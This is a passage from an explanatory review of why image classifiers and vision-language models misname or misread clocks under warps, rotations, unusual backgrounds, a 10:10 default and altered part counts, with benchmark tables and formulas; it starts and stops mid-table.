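| Gentle bend of the dial | Little | Errors if the model ignores how the numerals have moved | Reading |
| Thin, arrow-tipped hands | Very little | Hand swaps and misjudged directions | Reading |
| Another object's texture | Often a wrong label from older classifiers | Hands and numerals may be hard to see | Naming, with no printed figure for clocks |
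| Small tiles in random order | Often a wrong label from older classifiers, less often from newer ones | No time left to read | Naming, averaged over 16 categories |

The first two predictions about naming do not depend on whether classifiers rely on texture or local shape. A gentle bend preserves both, so a classifier that relies on either should still answer "clock". This reasoning does not extend to a severe bend, which also distorts the numerals and the hands. None of these classifier studies bent a dial or changed a clock's hands, so even the predictions for mild changes remain untested here.

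Reading a clock depends much more on how its parts are arranged than naming it does. Clocks at 3:00 and 9:00 have the same rim, numerals and hands, and differ only in where the hour hand points. They resemble a visual anagram, in which the same parts are arranged differently. But training on object labels rewards a network for telling a wolf from an elephant, not for telling 3:00 from 9:00.

A good anagram score, which reflects sensitivity to the arrangement of an animal's parts, therefore does not guarantee that an encoder will help a model tell the time. Google built Gemma 3 on a version of SigLIP, the encoder family with some of the best anagram scores, yet Gemma3-12B read only 2% of Choi and colleagues' clock photographs correctly. That version of SigLIP may differ from the ones that Doshi and colleagues tested, and Gemma's language model may have lost information that the encoder had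 kept.

Reliance on small patterns could also explain why models confuse the two hands. A hand's thickness is visible in a patch a few pixels wide, but to compare lengths a model has to follow each hand from the centre to the tip, across several patches. A model that depends on local patterns should therefore tell the hands apart by thickness and start to swap them when both are thin.

GPT-4.1's errors fit this prediction, since it swapped the hands on many clocks with thin, arrow-tipped hands and on none of the ordinary ones. A preference for surface texture would not explain the swaps, because changing the hands barely alters the clock's surface. The match is only suggestive, because GPT-4.1 is a vision-language model of unknown design and most of the evidence for local patterns comes from older classifiers. A proper test would vary the hands' length and thickness separately. If the explanation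 is right, the model should rarely swap hands that differ only in thickness but often swap hands that differ only in length.

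## Warped shapes and unusual viewpoints

If image classifiers rely on small patterns, they should give a gently bent clock the same label as an undistorted one. Researchers have tested such predictions on many everyday objects by warping pictures of them or turning the objects themselves. Most of these tests were done before 2025 on classifiers that are now old, so they are more useful for understanding the origins of the problem than for judging current models.

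### How a small warp changes a network's output

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, measured how strongly classifiers react when a picture bends slightly. A diffeomorphism is a smooth warp that doesn't tear or fold the picture, as if someone had printed it on a rubber sheet and stretched parts of the sheet. If $x(s)$ is the brightness of the picture at position $s$, the warped picture is

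$$[\tau x](s) = x(s - \tau(s)),$$

where $\tau(s)$ is the distance and direction of the shift at that position. The researchers made each warp by adding up random sine waves. They left out the fastest waves, so that neighbouring points would move together, and held the edges of the picture still. In their main results, points near the centre moved by about one pixel.

Some networks react strongly to any change in a picture, so their reaction to a warp means little by itself. Petrini and colleagues therefore divided it by the reaction to random noise of the same size:

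$$R_f = \frac{\langle \lVert f(\tau x) - f(x) \rVert^2 \rangle}{\langle \lVert f(x+\eta) - f(x) \rVert^2 \rangle}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for the picture $x$. The numerator is the squared distance between the outputs for the warped and original pictures. The denominator is the same distance when the warp is replaced by random noise $\eta$, scaled to change the pixel values by as much overall as an average warp does. The angle brackets denote the median over many pictures and many random warps or noise patterns. A ratio of 1 means that warps and noise move the output equally far. Because the distances are squared, a ratio of 0.01 means that a warp moves the output a tenth as far as noise does.

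Before training, the ratio was close to 1, so the networks' design alone gave them no special tolerance of warps. Training lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in most tests of two modern convolutional designs. The researchers then compared 15 designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten categories. The share of new photographs that a network got wrong, $\epsilon$, roughly followed

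$$\epsilon \approx 0.2\sqrt{R_f}.$$

A ratio of 1 corresponds to an error rate of 20%, a ratio of 0.1 to about 6%, and a ratio of 0.01 to 2%. The fit was very close, with a correlation of 0.97 between the logarithms of the ratio and the error rate.

Sensitivity to warps alone predicted the error rate much less well. As the training set grew, the networks always became more sensitive to noise, while their sensitivity to warps rose in some cases and fell in others. Petrini and colleagues suggest that an accurate classifier's output must change sharply at the border between two categories, which makes the classifier sensitive to noise. A network that is largely insensitive to warps can learn those borders from fewer examples.

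This is a correlation, and the error rate is for ordinary photographs, not warped ones. A shift of one pixel in 32 is also much gentler than the bend in a soft watch. The result shows that good classifiers learn to tolerate slight warps, but not how much bending they can tolerate before they mislabel an image.

Tolerating warps could even be a disadvantage for telling the time. A smooth warp can twist the middle of a dial while the rim and numerals stay put, so that the hands point at different numerals. The picture still shows a clock, so a model can classify it correctly without detecting the change, but it has to detect the change to read the time correctly.

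### Stronger warps shown to people and classifiers

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three classifiers on 12 kinds of altered photographs. The photographs covered the same 16 categories as the cue-conflict images, including clocks. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to interrupt further processing, and then clicked on a category. People and classifiers did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on everything else, and by a wide margin on blurred, rotated and warped pictures.

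The warped pictures, called eidolons, came from a program that pushes parts of an image out of place. A setting called reach controls how far the parts move. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier report on some of the same experiments, gives the scores for the version that best preserves local detail. People and classifiers differed most at a reach of 8, where people chose the right category 75.3% of the time and three classifiers averaged 38.3%. Guessing would give 6.25%. Both did well with very weak warps but could not recognise anything with very strong ones.

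Classifiers rely on local patterns, so it is a little surprising that they did so badly on warps that preserve local detail. Perhaps the warps left the finest detail intact but damaged somewhat larger parts, such as an ear or a wheel, which Burgert and colleagues found important to ResNet-50.

These accuracies are averages over all 16 categories, so they do not show whether clocks were easier or harder to classify than the rest. A separate score for clocks could also mislead, because the classifiers gave the same few answers more often as the images got worse. Under strong noise, for example, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image "bottle", so it would have scored nearly 100% on bottles without recognising any of them. If a classifier labelled most images "clock" under some warp, its score on clocks would be just as misleading.

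Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on altered pictures. A network trained on one kind of alteration beat people on that kind, but usually gained little on others. Even a network trained on eight kinds of picture scored only 11 to 14% on a type of noise missing from its training, whereas a network trained on that noise scored over 70%. The researchers left out eidolons, which take too long to generate, so the experiment does not show whether training on one warp helps with another.

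### Elastic warps in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. One of them, the elastic transformation, stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. To compare kinds of damage that differ in difficulty, they divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

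$$\text{CE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

where $E_s$ is the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong at strength $s$. AlexNet therefore scores 100 on every kind of damage, and lower scores are better.

| Classifier | Errors on undamaged photographs | Elastic warps | Average of all 15 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
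| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 97 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 90 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 85 | 76.7 |

ResNet-50 came three years after AlexNet and improved much less on warped photographs than on undamaged ones. It made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on undamaged photographs, but 85% as many on elastic warps. The improvement was smaller only on blur like that of frosted glass.

Part of this difference arises because severe damage pushes every classifier's error rate towards 100%, which pushes the score towards 100 as well. But VGG-19 made over a third fewer errors than AlexNet on undamaged photographs and almost as many as AlexNet on elastic warps, so its better accuracy evidently did not depend on features that survive warping. ImageNet-C has no human scores, so we can't tell from it how many of the warped objects people would have recognised.

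### Familiar objects in strange poses

Turning an object changes its picture more than a mild warp does, because it hides some parts and reveals others. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this with detailed 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. Inception-v3, a Google classifier, correctly labelled 83% of pictures showing the objects from common angles. When the researchers placed and turned the objects at random, the median object got the right label in only 3.09% of pictures.

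The 97% figure reflects distance as well as viewing angle, so it isn't the share of angles from which the classifier failed. The random placement made many objects appear very small, and most of the correct answers came when the object was close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues did not measure how many of these pictures people could identify.

A second experiment separated the effects. The researchers took poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and changed one thing at a time to a new random value. These are the typical shares of changes that led to a wrong label:

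| What changed | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Position, left or right | 42% |
| Position, up or down | 49% |
| Turn about the vertical axis | 69% |
| Distance from the camera | 81% |
| Roll | 81% |
| Tip forwards or backwards | 83% |

The smallest rotation that changed the label was typically between 8° and 10°. This probably overstates how fragile the classifier is on ordinary photographs, because the starting poses were random ones that it happened to classify correctly, and some must have been close to poses it gets wrong.

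Inception-v3 did far better on ball-shaped objects, which look similar from every side. A round wall clock only partly shares this advantage. Its outline stays the same when it turns like a wheel, but it becomes a narrow ellipse when seen from the side, and the numerals narrow too.

The problem may lie mainly in the photographs used for training. *Objaverse* (2022) points out that few people would crouch behind a television to photograph it. It also repeated the experiment with a much larger collection of 3D models and again found that accuracy fell dramatically at unusual angles. When Alcorn and colleagues added strange poses to AlexNet's training pictures, its error rate fell from 99.7% to 6.7% on the objects it had trained on, but was still 89.2% on different objects from the same categories. The network had mostly learned what particular buses and trucks look like from odd angles, though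 30 objects may have been too few for it to learn anything more general.

### Household objects at random angles

Computer-drawn objects on plain backgrounds may be hard for classifiers simply because they look artificial. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues avoided this problem in *ObjectNet*, a 2019 test set of real photographs. They paid people to photograph objects at home with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on other test sets, while people reached about 95% in a small pilot study.

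Borji (2020) argued in *ObjectNet Dataset* that part of this drop came from the number of objects in the photographs rather than from viewpoint. Many of the photographs contain several objects, but a classifier can give only one label. Borji drew a box around the intended object in each of the 18,574 photographs whose categories also appear in ImageNet, and ran six classifiers on the contents of the boxes. Their accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

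Borji estimates that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even after the largest of these gains. Unusual angles probably cause some of that gap, but the photographs also contain poor light, hands covering objects and unusual examples of a category. *ObjectNet* shows that the weakness extends to real photographs, but the experiments with 3D models are better evidence that turning an object is enough to cause the weakness.

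### People also need time

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 people, five image classifiers and seven vision-language models on the same pictures. The pictures were made from 3D models of 51 objects, each shown upright and in one or two unusual poses. The viewer chose between two labels, so guessing would be right about half the time. Half the people first saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, and all of them later saw the same pictures with no time limit.

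| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

With only two options, a viewer could score 67% by recognising a third of the objects and guessing the rest. People with no time limit took about two seconds per picture and made almost no mistakes, but with 40 milliseconds they did barely better than the classifiers.

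The choice of poses lowered the classifiers' scores. The researchers picked the poses using another classifier, EfficientNet, which had mislabelled nearly half of them. EfficientNet failed on only about 14.5% of random poses, so the poses it mislabelled were heavily over-represented. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and 54.2% on the others. Weighting the two groups by how common they are among random poses gives roughly 76%, a better estimate for such poses than 67%. Even on the easier group, the classifiers scored below people, who were close to 100%, so the gap was real but smaller than in the table.

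The closest object to a clock in this test was a digital watch, which EfficientNet labelled "chain" in one pose. This is a single picture, and a digital watch has no hands, but it shows that a model can mislabel a timepiece that is turned far enough. Ollikka and colleagues mention a hidden watch face as one reason people with little time also found recognition hard.

People who saw the images only briefly had similar scores to the classifiers but made different mistakes. After allowing for agreement by chance, the classifiers' errors matched each other's more closely than they matched people's. All five classifiers called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches. Most people used its overall structure and identified it correctly. People who saw a jellyfish for 40 milliseconds often mistook it for a lampshade, which has a similar shape, whereas the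 classifiers may have used the pattern on its body. These examples fit the evidence that classifiers rely on local patterns, although the researchers did not vary pattern and structure separately.

Extra time may help people because signals travel back and forth between areas of the visual system, whereas the classifiers process each picture in a single pass. People could also have gathered more information from a longer view. Eye movements can't be the whole explanation, because people already improved a great deal when viewing time rose from 40 to 150 milliseconds, which is too short for several glances.

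Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about one point below people with no time limit, so at least one model handled unusual poses well in 2024. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on the same question and pictures. The reason for Gemini's success is unclear. Google may have trained it on more pictures of rotated objects, and it might even have seen some of the 3D models, which were available online.

### Rotated pictures in 2025 and 2026

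*RotBench* (2025) tested whether vision-language models can tell how far a picture is rotated. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always recognised an upright picture and identified over 70% of upside-down ones. But every model tested had trouble telling a 90° rotation from a 270° rotation, which are quarter turns in opposite directions.

This confusion matters more for reading a clock than for naming it. If a clock hangs with its 12 on the right and a model assumes the 12 is on the left, it will misjudge both hands by 180°. Its hour reading will be about six hours out and its minute reading exactly 30 minutes out. The mistake is easy to detect in principle, because the hour hand will always be 15° from the nearest position that fits the minute reading, which is the largest mismatch possible. A model that goes by the numerals would not make the mistake.

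*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tests vision-language models on pictures and words that take on a new meaning when turned upside down. The models could recognise the rotated version when they saw it but failed to predict it from the original, and their final answers sometimes favoured the view they were shown. A model with this weakness might recognise an upside-down clock but still struggle if it tried to picture the dial the right way up before reading it.

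By 2024, the best models could name turned objects almost as well as people, at least in a test with two options. The 2026 result also suggests that recognising a rotated picture is no longer the main difficulty. Neither newer test compares object-naming scores with human ones, so they do not show how far weaker models have caught up. For warped objects, the 37-point gap on eidolons comes from networks that are about a decade old, so applying it to current models would be a mistake. CLIP's near-human results on shuffled tiles suggest that newer encoders cope much better with damaged shapes, although shuffling a picture is different from bending it.

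Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly at reading even the clean clock images in Hu and colleagues' test, so a model that can name an object from almost any angle may still be unable to read a dial shown head-on.

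## Background and expectation

A model can also misjudge an object that looks normal, because it may answer from what usually goes with the object. It may guess the label from the setting, since cows are common in pastures and rare on beaches. It may also guess details from the kind of object, since most dogs have four legs and most watches in advertisements show 10:10. These guesses are usually right, so tests on ordinary photographs rarely reveal them.

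### Animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial labelling service on photographs of cows. The service identified a cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the service's five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal.

To measure the effect, the researchers used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Each camera's background hardly changes between pictures, so a network can learn to associate a particular hillside with a particular animal. They trained the classifier Inception-v3 on pictures from 10 locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from the same locations on other days and from nine new locations. The table shows how often it chose the wrong label from a set of 15 animal labels.

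| Pictures | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error rate more than doubled at new locations, with or without cropping. Cropping cut the increase from 22 percentage points to 11, so the wider surroundings probably caused part of the problem. The rest could come from the background still visible inside the crop, or from other differences between locations, such as whether the camera lights the scene with infrared or a white flash. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a new location, and background is only part of that effect. Researchers still use these photographs to test changes of location, as in *WildIng* (2026).

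### Separating the object from the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs by cutting out the objects. They sorted the photographs into nine broad categories, such as dogs, birds, insects and vehicles, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Classifiers they trained and tested on backgrounds alone were right 40 to 50% of the time.

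The researchers then pasted each object onto the background of another photograph, either from the same category or from a random one. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference between them shows the effect of a mismatched background. Accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower with random-category backgrounds than with same-category ones for classifiers trained on the whole of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for those trained only on the nine categories. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, scored 96.2% on the untouched photographs, 82.3% with same-category backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones, so pasting lowered its accuracy more than the mismatch did.

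In the same study, Xiao and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a classifier name the background's category. This is a worst case, because they searched for the most misleading background for each object. They conclude that classifiers need the background to label about 35% of the pictures correctly. They counted pictures that a classifier labelled correctly when whole but incorrectly after they pasted the object onto a random background. Some of those errors must come from the pasting, and a misleading background can cause more errors than having no background, so 35% is probably too high.

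More accurate classifiers tended to get more information from backgrounds alone, but they also tended to lose less accuracy when the background was wrong. Apparently, a classifier can learn to use the background without depending on it.

### Increasingly unlikely settings

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects pasted into less and less suitable backgrounds. To measure how badly an object and a background matched, they used the final layer of trained classifiers. That layer has a list of weights for each label, and labels for similar-looking things have similar lists. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the lists for labels $i$ and $j$, their distance is

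$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert\,\lVert u_j \rVert}.$$

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. They then compared the pasted object's label with the label of the object originally in front of the background.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models, by 9 to 19 points between the best and worst matches. Putting the object on a plain or noisy background instead of its natural one lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. When six of the models were shown only a background, they gave the missing object's label 13.3% of the time on average, choosing from 1,000 labels.

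This distance measures how alike two objects look to a classifier, not how often they occur together. When the researchers used distances based on word meanings instead, accuracy no longer followed the same pattern. With some backgrounds, accuracy rose rather than fell as the mismatch grew. Natural scenes caused most of the harm, while scenes of human surroundings more often helped. A station clock in a meadow may therefore be harder to label than the same clock in an unlikely room, but this is a guess from averages over hundreds of categories.

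Bersch and colleagues also looked inside ViT-B/16, a classifier that divides a picture into patches, as vision encoders do. In some of its errors, many patches pointed to the correct label, but the network chose another when it combined them into a single answer. The correct label was nearly always still among its top five. A simple rule for choosing between the top two labels corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, though the researchers tuned the rule on the same pictures. But in most of the extra errors in unlikely settings, few patches pointed to the object at all.

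Vision-language models have similar trouble. *ORIC* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 found the computer mouse in an office scene but missed a train. The test does not show how common such errors are, because GPT-5 helped choose objects that would be hard to recognise. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) reports that the scene helped models when an object belonged there and distracted them when it did not.

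### Context is useful evidence

People use context too, as Xiao and colleagues point out, and they are often right to do so. Suppose a round white shape on a wall could be a clock or a plate. Let $x$ be the shape's appearance and $b$ the background. If the background doesn't affect how clocks and plates look, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{clock}\mid x,b)}{P(\text{plate}\mid x,b)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{clock})}{P(x\mid \text{plate})}\times\frac{P(\text{clock}\mid b)}{P(\text{plate}\mid b)}.$$

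If the shape is too blurred to tell a clock from a plate, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds depend only on the background. In a kitchen where clocks are four times as common on the walls as plates, the odds are 4 to 1 for a clock. If the picture clearly shows hands and numerals, the first ratio might be 10,000. Then the odds are 100 to 1 for a clock even on a wall where plates are 100 times as common as clocks.

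A good reader should therefore rely on the setting when the object is unclear and almost ignore it when the object is clear. A drop in accuracy on pasted pictures shows a fault only if the objects are clear enough to identify without the setting. Many are, but some are small or badly cut out, and people would probably lose some accuracy on those too.

Ignoring context can also reduce accuracy. Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer helped to predict the label. It was 17 points more accurate than an ordinary classifier when the background was random, but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

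### Why clocks show 10:10

At 10:10 the hour hand is 55° to the left of the 12 and the minute hand 60° to the right. This nearly symmetrical arrangement leaves room for a maker's name below the 12. Cazzaniga cites a 2017 experiment by Karim and colleagues in which people responded more positively to watches set to 10:10. Whatever the reason for the convention, 10:10 is probably the most common time in photographs of clocks.

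A model trained on photographs of clocks showing 10:10 can be biased towards that answer, wherever the hands point. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted how often models answered 10:10 in MeasureBench, a test of reading clocks and other instruments. They had avoided photographs of clocks showing 10:10 and set the computer-generated clocks to random times, so almost every such answer was wrong.

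| Model | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 29.7% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4 | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0% | 1.9% |

The percentages are out of 118 photographs and 270 generated images, so GPT-5 answered 10:10 for 24 of the photographs. A perfect reader would answer 10:10 for about one in 720 clocks set at random.

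Most models answered 10:10 more often on photographs, perhaps because photographs look more like the advertisements in their training data. This tendency does not seem to come from the vision encoder alone. The 7B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL have encoders of the same size, but they answered 10:10 on 24%, 21% and 73% of the photographs, respectively.

We cannot tell from these rates whether a model could see the hands. It might fail to make them out and fall back on the most common time, which is a sensible guess. Or it might detect the hands well enough and still give the expected answer. After Lin and colleagues trained the 7B version on instruments that included clocks with evenly spread times, its rate on photographs dropped from 24% to 3%. We would expect this drop under either explanation, because the training both removed the reason to expect 10:10 and gave the model practice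 in reading hands.

Other values can also be typical. On instruments in general, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave multiples of ten far more often than they occurred.

### Image generators that return to 10:10

Cazzaniga also tested whether a request for a different time could overcome this tendency in image generators. Each picture was supposed to contain three clocks, showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The request gave no time, gave the times in digits, described where each hand should point, or combined that description with a drawing of the three dials. These are the results for 20 current generators:

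| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a drawing | 75% | 2% |

Describing the hands worked no better than giving the time in digits. The drawing raised the share of fully correct pictures by 37 percentage points compared with digits (95% confidence interval 28 to 45) on the 18 of the 20 generators that could accept one. A repeat on a second platform, with 12 of the same generators, gave a smaller gain of 22 points, partly because several of these already did well with digits.

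Some generators set the hands to 10:10 regardless of the written time in the prompt. MAI Image 2.5 did this for every clock, whether the prompt used digits or words, but got all nine pictures right when it was given the drawing. In an earlier trial, Seedream 4 4K printed the requested times of 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in the date windows of three watches but left all the hands at 10:10. It evidently processed the times but did not convert them into hand positions.

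A generator can copy the angles from the drawing, so it doesn't need to do that conversion. But the drawing also made some clocks flatter and plainer, and a plain dial may be easier to draw correctly. We therefore can't attribute the whole gain to the angles.

When times were given in digits, 57% of the clocks drawn by the 20 generators were wrong, and 44% of the wrong clocks showed 10:10. The tendency to draw 10:10 therefore explains only some of the mistakes. It is also avoidable, since GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time correctly from digits alone.

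### Familiar objects with one detail changed

A wrong answer of 10:10 could mean that a model failed to see the hands. This explanation is less likely when the changed detail is easy to see. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of 91 animals, making three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They also changed logos, flags, chess sets and game boards, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked five models to count the legs, stripes or pieces.

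All five models correctly named and counted the unaltered subjects. On the altered versions, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar value. For animals with an extra leg, their average accuracy was 2.1%. GPT-4.1, the model from the distorted-clock test, did best on the animals, with 9.5%.

Yes-or-no questions about optical illusions inflate the models' overall average. The models scored 51% on those questions, about what guessing would achieve, but averaged only 11.4% on the other six subjects. The test was not trivial for people either, who scored between about 45% and 96% under time pressure.

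In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test with 554 pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture was normal and the other showed an unusual number of some part, such as four ears on a rabbit. They kept most counts small so that counting itself would be easy. Sixteen newer models chose from four possible answers.

| Viewer | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
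|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |

The human scores are based on majority votes of 25 people per picture, so a typical individual probably did somewhat worse, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap between people and models. On altered pictures, 77% of the models' wrong answers were the usual count. If the models were just bad at counting, their wrong answers would have been spread over other numbers.

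The models missed removed parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual count for 64 to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, but for only 22 to 36% of those with parts added. By comparison, the 2.1% accuracy on Vo and colleagues' pictures of animals with extra legs seems surprisingly low. But their five models were older, and a fifth leg on a four-legged animal is less conspicuous than five heads on a giraffe.

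### Newer models do better

*SABRE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on Vo and colleagues' test, compared with 20.25% for the best of the original five models. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used 128 questions from the same test. GPT-6 Luna scored 50.8%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 62.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, scored 74.7%. The *BaseRSI* scores are not directly comparable with the original ones because they cover only a sample of the questions, but the improvement is clearly large.

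Zhang and colleagues then edited Qwen's weights to reproduce the benefit of a closer view of the picture and of a step-by-step counting procedure. The edit for the closer view alone raised the score to 78.4%, and adding the edit for the counting procedure raised it to 91.1%. Seeing the details was apparently not the main obstacle. Because the researchers developed the edits partly on other questions from the same benchmark, the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of alteration.

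*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) found that more targeted training transferred poorly. Before training, two small Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0% on the altered animals. After training on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs, they scored 22 to 35% on the animals but improved little on other altered objects.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar weakness in somewhat older models on a different set of altered pictures. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones, where more of its errors matched the expected answer.

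### Correct naming can cause a wrong reading

A model that did not recognise a dog would have no reason to default to four legs. Correctly recognising the animal could therefore cause the model to miscount its legs, and several experiments support this.

When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name on the altered pictures, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. Alzahrani and colleagues instead removed the name from the question, replacing words such as "parrot" with "animal", and this made almost no difference. The models evidently recognised the subject from the picture alone.

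Alzahrani and colleagues also blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal or object harder to recognise. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, a small gain next to the 42-point difference between normal and altered pictures. However, models can still recognise an animal from its unblurred legs. The blur also showed the models where to look, so weaker recognition may not explain the whole gain.

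Vo and colleagues got a much larger gain, from 17% to 38%, by removing the background. They cut the animal or logo out of photographs, but they often substantially redrew flags and game boards, which changed the familiar object as well as its setting. The result fits the idea that recognition triggers the usual answer, but it does not show how much a photograph's background contributes.

The missing information often seems to be available inside the model. Vo and colleagues trained probes on the output of vision encoders and recovered the number of legs with 95% accuracy. The probes could also have picked up traces of the image editing, so this figure may overstate what the encoders recorded. In a more direct test, Alzahrani and colleagues made models give more weight to the image patches containing the relevant parts, which raised accuracy by 3.3 points without adding new information. Prompting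 the models to count only what was visible, with a warning that the pictures might be altered, helped about as much and raised average accuracy to 53.8%.

### Which clock errors expectation can explain

Expecting a typical time can explain why a model answers 10:10 for a clock that shows something else. This expectation should usually be weaker than the expectation that a dog has four legs, because nearly every dog does, while clocks show hundreds of different times.

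Defaulting to 10:10 probably had little effect on GPT-4.1 in Fu and colleagues' test. The model's errors on the ordinary clocks totaled about 35,000 seconds, or less than ten hours. A default answer of 10:10 would be off by three hours on average, so that total allows for only about three such answers among the 150, even if the model read all the other clocks perfectly. On the clocks with thin, arrow-tipped hands, the errors in the 99 readings without a hand swap allow for about eight.

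A bias towards a typical time does not explain the 45 hand swaps, because it would make the wrong answers cluster around that time. A swapped reading depends on where the hands point, so when clocks are set to random times, the wrong answers are scattered around the dial. In rare cases, an answer fits both explanations. For example, swapping the hands at 1:51 gives about 10:09.

Expectations about a clock's form, such as a thick hour hand or a round dial, could still cause models to confuse the hour and minute hands or misread bent or mirrored dials. Those errors vary with the time shown.

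Expectation does not explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro was often a minute early on one clock and a minute late on the next. Nor does a preference for 10:10 explain the poor scores of models that rarely give that answer. Llama 4 Scout never answered 10:10 on the photographs of clocks, yet it correctly read only 8.2% of the photographed dials in MeasureBench, which include both clocks and gauges.

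## Whether one error spreads to the rest

A model that misreads a distorted clock may have swapped the hands, misjudged a hand's direction or given the wrong hour for a hand near a numeral. Each of these errors could occur alone or cause the others. Fu and colleagues concluded from GPT-4.1's errors that confusion about one part of a clock also makes the model worse at reading other parts. Two weaker claims are easily confused with this one, and testing each of the three requires a different comparison.

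| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| One mistake makes the final answer very wrong | The model's answer against the answer it would have given without that mistake |
| Mistakes occur together | How often the model gets both hands right, against how often it would if its errors on the two hands were unrelated |
| Changing one feature makes the model worse at reading another (spread of error) | Readings of an unchanged feature before and after a change to its neighbour |

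The first two can be true without any spread of error.

### One misread hand can put the time an hour out

Misplacing a clock's hour hand causes a larger error than misplacing the minute hand by the same amount. If a reader places the minute hand one numeral too far round, the time is off by five minutes, but the same mistake with the hour hand puts it off by an hour.

*A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* includes a hand-drawn clock at 11:15 whose hands point between the numerals. The model correctly read the long hand as pointing to the 3 but read the short hand as pointing to the 10, and answered 10:15. Claude Opus 5 made a similar error on a sharp photograph of a tower clock, one of the examples in *Time Wizard*. It answered 4:28 when the clock showed 3:28. In both cases, correcting the reading of the hour hand corrects the whole answer, so the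 size of the error doesn't show how well the model read the minute hand.

GPT-4.1's hand swaps, which caused most of its total error on the altered clocks, also fall under this claim.

### Hard pictures cause errors on both hands

If a model's errors on the hour and the minutes were unrelated, the share of clocks on which it got both right would be the product of the two separate shares:

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{hour}) \times P(\text{minutes}).$$

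Choi and colleagues report all three shares for their photographs of real clocks, so we can check this.

| Model | Hour right | Minutes right | Both, if unrelated | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
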